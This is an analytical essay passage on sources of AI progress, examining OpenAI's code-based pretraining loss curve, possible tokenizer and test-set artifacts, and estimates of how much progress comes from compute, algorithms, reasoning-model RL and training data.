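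Microsoft's model gives better evidence about methods because the company disclosed its hardware. Microsoft pretrained MAI-2 Base on 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). That is 14.6 million GPU-hours. The run would have taken 4 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice as much as GPT-4, assuming 30 to 40% utilisation and the peak speed used above for Astra.

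This is probably an overestimate. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active, so using that much compute would mean training it on 80 to 110 trillion tokens, several times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Lower utilisation is more likely.

MAI-2 Base therefore reached 0.819 with at most about twice GPT-4's compute. By the rule used in the table, doubling compute removes about 10% of the avoidable loss. The fall from 0.91 to 0.819 is 10% of the total loss, so extra compute could explain the whole fall only if the floor were zero, meaning that OpenAI's code was perfectly predictable. With a floor of 0.5, the fall is 22% of the avoidable loss. Unless the general scaling law is badly wrong for this test, better data and methods must have contributed much of the improvement over GPT-4.

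Microsoft claims that MAI-2 Base was 4 to 12 times as compute-efficient in pretraining as DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*. Microsoft made the comparison itself, and the wide range suggests that the advantage depends heavily on the test. The claim still supports the same conclusion, as does a METR employee's remark quoted by thezvi. The employee, writing in a personal capacity, thinks that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently.

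RL may have improved pretraining too. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI pools the data it buys for its post-training programmes and reuses it in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and post-training that uses selected material. If this lowered the loss of later base models, some of the apparent gain from pretraining came from work on RL. Pachocki accepts that better methods can make the phases harder to distinguish.

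### Is the shape of the curve an artifact?

Thezvi reports that Toby Ord is concerned the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Thezvi doubts this but considers it possible. It could happen in several ways, which would distort different parts of the curve.

One is a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then moved to o200k with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, so it can often represent the same text with fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information and is harder to predict.

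Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and GPT-4's loss averages 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer needs only 950 tokens, an equally good model will average 910 ÷ 950, or 0.96 per token. A newer model that averaged 0.91 would have a total loss 5% lower than GPT-4's.

If the losses weren't corrected for the tokenizer change, they would therefore hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the flat stretch might really have been a slight decline. The change would not explain the fall in 2026, which came long afterward. For the tokenizer alone to cause that fall, OpenAI would have had to adopt one that splits code into about 20% more tokens, but o200k splits it into fewer.

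Suleyman suggests a remedy for comparisons between companies, which is to report bits per byte:

bits per byte = (log-perplexity ÷ 0.693) × (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes)

At four bytes per token, a log-perplexity of 0.819 is about 0.30 bits per byte. A file's size in bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer, so two models that predict the file equally well get the same score. Taylor and McCoy's benchmark corrects for tokenizer differences for the same reason.

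The choice of test text is a more serious problem for 2026. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed snapshot of company code, and a model can get better at code without improving equally at everything else. Raschka lists the amount of code in the training mix among the unglamorous choices that still improve pretraining. If OpenAI raised that amount for its 2026 models, their loss on code would have fallen faster than their loss on history or medicine. If the snapshot includes code written by OpenAI's own models, later models from the same family may also predict its style easily.

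Pachocki acknowledges in a footnote that GPT-2's and GPT-3's ability to predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what OpenAI trained them on. This caveat also applies, less strongly, to any later change in the training mix. He chose the internal codebase because OpenAI now relies on it most to follow its progress in pretraining.

GPT-4.5 did well on this test even though its greatest strength was factual knowledge and it gained little on SWE-bench. This is some evidence that log-perplexity on code reflects more than a model's specialisation in programming. A second series, measured on general text, would be much stronger evidence. If it had the same shape, neither the training mix nor the style of OpenAI's code could explain the fall in log-perplexity.

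OpenAI also admits that the test set is small, according to thezvi. This affects the exact values more than the trend. Every model predicted the same text, so an unusually hard or easy file affects all of them, and much of the error cancels out when we compare models. Random error also tends to scatter points up and down, but several successive models in 2026 moved in the same direction. A small sample from one company could still be unrepresentative of code in general.

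These objections weaken the claim that OpenAI's base models made no progress before 2026, and they leave the size of the later acceleration uncertain. But they give little reason to doubt that pretraining improved. Microsoft's result also supports that improvement, because a different company trained the model and tested it on the same data.

### Google and Anthropic

That comparison was possible only because Microsoft had OpenAI's permission and access to its test data, and used the same tokenizer. Google and Anthropic have published no comparable figures, so the evidence about their pretraining is indirect.

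SemiAnalysis wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic, xAI and "especially Google" had gained significantly from scaling up pretraining while OpenAI was relying on an old base model. It estimates that by the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had used less than 5% as much compute for post-training the model as for pretraining it. It thinks Google did more post-training for Gemini 3, but still less than its rivals. These are an outside firm's estimates, and post-training can produce a large gain with a small share of compute, as DeepSeek-R1 showed. But if the estimates are roughly right, the two-period reading applies to OpenAI but not to the whole frontier. Google had a competitive model in 2025 while emphasizing pretraining more, so the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss reflects that company's choices and difficulties more than any general limit on pretraining.

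Not even this kind of estimate is available for Anthropic's later model, Claude Mythos. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, strongly suspects that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contains equivalent loss figures, though he has no private information. Thezvi urged Anthropic to publish them but noted that it might not be able to do so immediately, because it had recently listed its shares and securities law restricted what it could say during a quiet period lasting until 14 December. Publishing the figures could also lead people to ask why Anthropic had left them out of its listing documents.

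## Does compute growth still explain most progress?

The best-known estimate of how much AI progress comes from compute is also based on pretraining loss. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) attributes 60 to 95% of the improvement in language models between 2012 and 2023 to growth in compute.

We can't simply apply that figure to 2026, because OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 even though its models got much better. The estimate therefore didn't measure most of that improvement. If "compute" means only the final training run, it probably explains at most half of OpenAI's progress since GPT-4. If it also includes the compute used for longer thinking, it may still explain more than half.

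### What the 2024 estimate measured

Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 models on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two standard collections of text. They fitted a formula in which loss depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

loss = A ÷ (N × n)^α + B ÷ (D × d)^β

The factors n and d grow by a fixed percentage each year to represent better methods, which make each parameter and token more effective. A, B, α and β are constants.

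By this fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency per year. Meanwhile, the compute that developers used doubled about every six months. On a logarithmic scale,

compute's share = ln(compute growth) ÷ [ln(compute growth) + ln(efficiency growth)]

Between 2014 and 2023, compute grew about a millionfold and efficiency about 22,000-fold, which gives compute a share of 58%.

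The published range of 60 to 95% comes from a different calculation, which compares pairs of models. It uses Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors, as we did above for training and answer length. Compute accounted for 59% of the progress from a 2012 recurrent network to a better one from 2016, and 95% of the progress from an early 2018 Transformer to GPT-2. The range therefore shows how much compute's share varies between pairs of models, rather than a margin of error.

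Ho and colleagues point out that compute and methods improved together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. They also note that the data contain no direct example of a 22,000-fold saving, and that the formula can't distinguish better data from better use of data, so it counts improvements in data quality as algorithmic progress.

The estimate may also give methods too much credit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* retrained older architectures with and without individual innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit grows with scale, and only the remaining factor of 2.6 applies at any scale, so most of the algorithmic gain would not have appeared without the growth in compute.

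The main problem with applying the estimate to the years after 2023 is that Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded chain-of-thought prompting, better fine-tuning and search. Their compute figure covers only pretraining, and their tests measure next-token prediction, which gives a model no chance to think for longer. Their data would not have shown any of the changes that produced o1.

### A faster trend since 2024

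The Epoch Capabilities Index does include those changes. It combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that, about 90% faster.

Epoch took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two joined straight lines to the records, trying 5,000 dates for the joint, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. Refitting to resampled data gave 90% intervals of 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the date and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. Two lines described the resampled data better than one in 80 to 90% of cases, depending on the penalty for extra complexity. An acceleration is likely, but its size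 is uncertain.

During the slower period, the record rose by 7 points in the year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then by less than 1 point in the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus. Part of the acceleration is a recovery from that unusually slow year, though Epoch found much the same result when it excluded models from before 2023.

### Did reasoning models cause it?

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break and about three weeks after the end of the 90% interval. Reasoning models could still be the cause. Two joined lines can't represent a sudden jump, so if scores jumped in September, the best-fitting break would come earlier.

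One data point probably also made the estimated date earlier. Epoch AI's 2025 data listed Gemini 1.5 Pro with 132 points and a May 2024 release date, which made it the record holder until September 2024. In the data Epoch AI used in September 2026, the May version has 127 points and the version released in late September 2024 has 133.

In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each predicted models released later. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions for the index, METR's time horizons and a group of mathematics benchmarks. On these measures, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code without external tools,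 a setting that developers have not focused on in RL. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be easy to miss.

But the index also suggests that progress sped up before reasoning models arrived. Among the models Epoch classes as non-reasoning, the top score rose only 1.4 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It then rose 10 points in less than 11 months, to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The rate is still about 10 points a year with GPT-4.5 excluded, so that model's very large pretraining run doesn't explain the speedup. These rates are rough, since each score is uncertain by several points, and some of the later models may have learned from the outputs of reasoning models. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already 2.4 points ahead of GPT-4 Turbo in June 2024, when there were no public reasoning models to learn from.

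*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, raises the same problem. It dates the start of the faster trend to February or March 2024 and notes that several models without a built-in chain of thought are on it. Epoch's fit to METR's data puts the break in October 2024. Because these estimates differ by seven or eight months, the date of the break alone is poor evidence for what caused it.

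Even a perfect match in time wouldn't tell us which part of the change mattered, because, as Epoch notes, heavier RL, more inference compute and long chains of thought all arrived within a few months. The index also doesn't hold inference compute constant. Its score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, comes from a run with 64,000 tokens of thinking. In its September 2026 update, Epoch reports growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones, but it classes every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. The reasoning trend therefore includes any other improvement since February 2025, such as better pretraining.

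*METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecasts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a sizable share of compute spending. If the acceleration came mainly from RL compute catching up with pretraining, growth should slow once it has caught up. The index was still rising in a straight line in June 2026, after xAI and Cursor had reached that point. This suggests that something else was contributing, but the evidence is weak because other developers may have reached that point later or not at all.

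### Later estimates of algorithmic progress

If methods now improve faster than they did before 2023, as Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), compute's share of progress should have fallen. Epoch had put algorithmic progress at about 3 times a year, measured by pretraining loss. Greenblatt guessed 4.5 times a year for practical tasks such as software engineering, because RL, better data and better inference software can improve a model's work without lowering its loss. He suspected that progress on loss alone had fallen below 3 times a year as developers shifted their attention away from it. He described his method as eyeballing and said he would be sympathetic to much higher estimates.

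*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several other estimates. One uses the prices of open models between April 2024 and November 2025 to calculate how quickly the inference compute needed for a given GPQA Diamond score fell, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

| Estimate | What became more efficient | Period | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
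| Ho and colleagues | pretraining, for a given loss | 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | pretraining, counting only gains that appear at any scale | 2012–2023 | 1.1 times | not given |
| Prices of open models | inference, for a given GPQA Diamond score | 2024–2025 | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Redwood Research | training, for a given ability at practical tasks | about 2023–2025 | 4.5 times | not given |
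| Tadepalli's combined estimate | mixed | mixed | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Making a model cheaper to run doesn't necessarily make it cheaper to train. The ranges also overlap too much to show whether algorithmic progress sped up after 2023.

Tadepalli also cites an estimate that attributes 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons to algorithmic progress and 54% to compute. This is closer to what we want to know, because time horizons reflect RL and longer thinking as well as pretraining. But Tadepalli gives a range of 31% to 71% for the algorithmic share, so either factor could be the larger one.

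Compute's share also depends on which models we compare. The next table applies the formula to OpenAI's models, using the earlier estimates of training compute and two rates of algorithmic progress.

| Change | Growth in training compute | Compute's share at 2.7 times a year | Compute's share at 4.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (2.0 years) | 10 times | 54% | 44% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 (2.4 years) | 2 times | 23% | 16% |
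| GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra (3.5 years) | 15 to 40 times | 44 to 52% | 34 to 41% |

The lower rate suits GPT-4.5 better because the model had no RL for reasoning, while the higher rate probably suits GPT-5 and Astra. Compute's share is lowest for GPT-5, mainly because OpenAI chose a small training run. Someone doing this calculation in August 2025 would have concluded that compute hardly mattered, but a year later they would have attributed a third or more of the progress since GPT-4 to it.

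### Has the compute-dominated period ended?

One argument that compute growth no longer explains most progress is that training runs have grown more slowly. GPT-5 took perhaps twice as much compute as GPT-4, but at the old rate of growth it would have taken about 28 times as much. Comparisons between models of the same period also suggest that compute isn't decisive. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored 147 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150 a month later. OpenAI's small o4-mini probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, at most a twenty-fifth of GPT-4.5's compute, but beat GPT-4.5 by 8 points.

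RL and inference use compute too, but counting RL changes little here because the estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 already include it. (It may matter more for o4-mini, if that model learned from the outputs of a larger one.) Counting inference raises compute's share much more. At Greenblatt's rate, GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was equivalent to about 74 times the training compute, but only a factor of 2 came from an actual increase in training compute. Suppose that reasoning supplied a factor of 10, as in Ho and Berg's central estimate for the first reasoning models, and that between half and four fifths of this depended on longer answers, as in the two analyses of the Claude pair. Counting that part as compute raises compute's share of the gain from 16% to between 43% and 59%.

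Whether compute explains most progress up to GPT-5 can depend on how we count inference. Neither way of counting is wrong, because the new training and the longer answers worked mostly in combination.

The next premise is that the new methods needed little compute. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with 5.5% as many GPU-hours as it had used for pretraining, and R1 scores 6.6 points higher than V3 on the index, more than a year's progress at the non-reasoning rate. Critics reply that the GPU-hours figure leaves out the experiments, which take up most of a developer's research compute. If larger research budgets led to the discoveries, compute growth also explains part of the algorithmic progress.

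We don't know how large that part is. According to Tadepalli, estimates of how well compute can substitute for researchers range from not at all to quite easily. OpenAI's staff also grew about 2.3-fold a year, so counting discoveries can't separate the effect of more researchers from that of more chips. The reply matters most for forecasts. If a shortage of chips stopped research budgets from growing, the search for new methods might slow too. It matters less for explaining why R1 was better than V3, because a company that copies a published method doesn't have to repeat the research behind it.

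Finally, the argument depends on what would have happened without compute growth. Greenblatt writes that a system trained in 2025 with the latest methods but only GPT-4's compute would not be much worse than o3. He concludes that most progress in the previous two years was algorithmic.

### Best scores at a fixed pretraining budget

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence against that claim in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used benchmark results for about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 that they tested themselves, nearly all with openly available parameters. For each benchmark, they plotted scores after post-training against the compute used to pretrain the base model, and drew an S-shaped curve that 98% of the models fell below. The curve estimates the best score a developer can realistically reach with a given amount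 of pretraining compute, and it rises with compute on all six benchmarks.

That alone doesn't show that compute drove progress over time, so Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. If post-training methods had improved substantially, many newer models would have scored above the old curve. On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the share of newer models above the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected 2%. On MATH level 5, the curve kept moving up, so newer models scored higher with the same pretraining compute.

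The results therefore support different answers for different tasks. On MMLU-Pro, base models already score close to the curve, so post-training adds little and developers mostly need better or larger pretraining to improve. On MATH level 5, base models score far below the curve, and better post-training has raised the scores the same base model can reach. This fits how GPT-4.5 compares with o3-mini: it is much stronger in factual knowledge and much weaker in mathematics.

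As a reply to Greenblatt, the study has three weaknesses. Its comparisons between periods run only from mid-2024 to March 2025, two months after R1 came out, so they mostly miss the spread of RL for reasoning. Developers may also give their largest base models the most careful post-training, in which case some of the gain attributed to compute comes from that post-training. Finally, compute is a useful but limited predictor. Using it reduced the average prediction loss on newer models by about a fifth, compared with a flat line that ignores compute. The study shows that pretraining compute still limits what later training can achieve, but it can't show that compute produced most of the gains at the frontier.

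### Is it really the data?

Most of these estimates treat data as part of either compute or methods. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that data is the main cause of progress. He argues that models have become only slightly better, if at all, at learning from each example, and that they have improved because developers gave them far more and better examples in every field they wanted the models to master.

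Patel includes RL in this. He describes it as a way to produce synthetic data, in which developers spend compute to find correct solutions for the model to learn from. This works only if the model already has some chance of success, so developers also pay experts to demonstrate tasks, write marking criteria and explain their reasoning. Data companies advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, draft securities filings or write market research. Patel says the industry earns billions of dollars a year.

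He also argues that scale can't replace this data. A person hears and reads perhaps 200 million tokens before adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. In the usual scaling law, limited model size and limited data each add a separate term to the loss, so even an infinitely large model removes only the term due to size. If the two terms are equal and the exponent for data is 0.28, as above, an infinitely large model could reach the same loss with a twelfth of the data (2^(1/0.28) ≈ 12). Patel's own figure is about a tenth. Either saving is far too small to close the gap with people.

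This is good evidence that models need a lot of data, but it isn't evidence that more data caused the progress since 2024, because models used data just as inefficiently before then.

Patel's evidence about recent progress is Epoch's estimate that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. A competitor can collect a model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but can't see the training settings or the details of the architecture. If those secrets drove progress, he reasons, catching up would take longer. But training on a model's answers passes on what that model learned by any route, including expensive RL, as when smaller models were trained on R1's answers. Competitors can also read published methods. The short lag shows that developers can copy abilities cheaply, but we can't infer from it how the leading model acquired them.

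Expert demonstrations also seem less necessary in some fields than Patel suggests. R1-Zero learned competition mathematics without them. It started from a base model that could already do some mathematics and trained on questions with known answers. Demonstrations probably matter more for legal or office work, where the internet contains fewer complete examples and programs can't easily check the result.

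### Separating data from RL compute

Developers usually add new tasks and more RL at the same time, so outsiders can't tell which one improved a model. Greenblatt thought in 2025 that a shortage of useful tasks was limiting RL more than a shortage of chips was. How to classify the work of making tasks is partly a matter of convention. He would not count human-written tasks or purchased data as algorithmic progress, because a developer can get more of them by spending more money. If a model generates the tasks, he thinks the compute it uses could count as training compute.

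An experiment can separate the two by changing one at a time.

| Change | If data is the limit | If RL compute is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| More RL compute on the same tasks | score levels off | score keeps rising |
| New tasks with the same RL compute | score rises | score hardly changes |

The controlled experiments described earlier found both patterns we would expect if data limited progress. Accuracy levelled off in Meta's longest run on a fixed set of problems, and new problems raised accuracy in Faro and colleagues' dice task without extra training steps. Among commercial models, Composer 2.5 comes closest to such a test, because Cursor increased the number of tasks far more than the compute. But Cursor also changed the feedback, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the additional tasks.

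These results suggest that data often limits how much RL can improve a model, while compute determines how close the model gets to that limit. They don't support Patel's stronger claim that data matters most overall. Chess models trained on the same type of puzzle kept improving with more RL compute, and those with better pretraining improved faster.

Comparing fields could help show whether expert data or RL with checkable answers better explains progress at the frontier. Fields such as contract drafting have plenty of data from paid experts but few answers that a program can check. Expert data would be the better explanation if models improved as quickly there as in mathematics, and RL would be if progress sped up mainly where programs can check the answers. Epoch's evidence of acceleration comes mostly from mathematics and programming, which slightly favours RL. But developers also collect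 a lot of data in those fields, and grading against experts' written criteria now lets them use RL where programs can't check the answers. Developers would have to publish how much data and RL compute they used in each field to settle the question.
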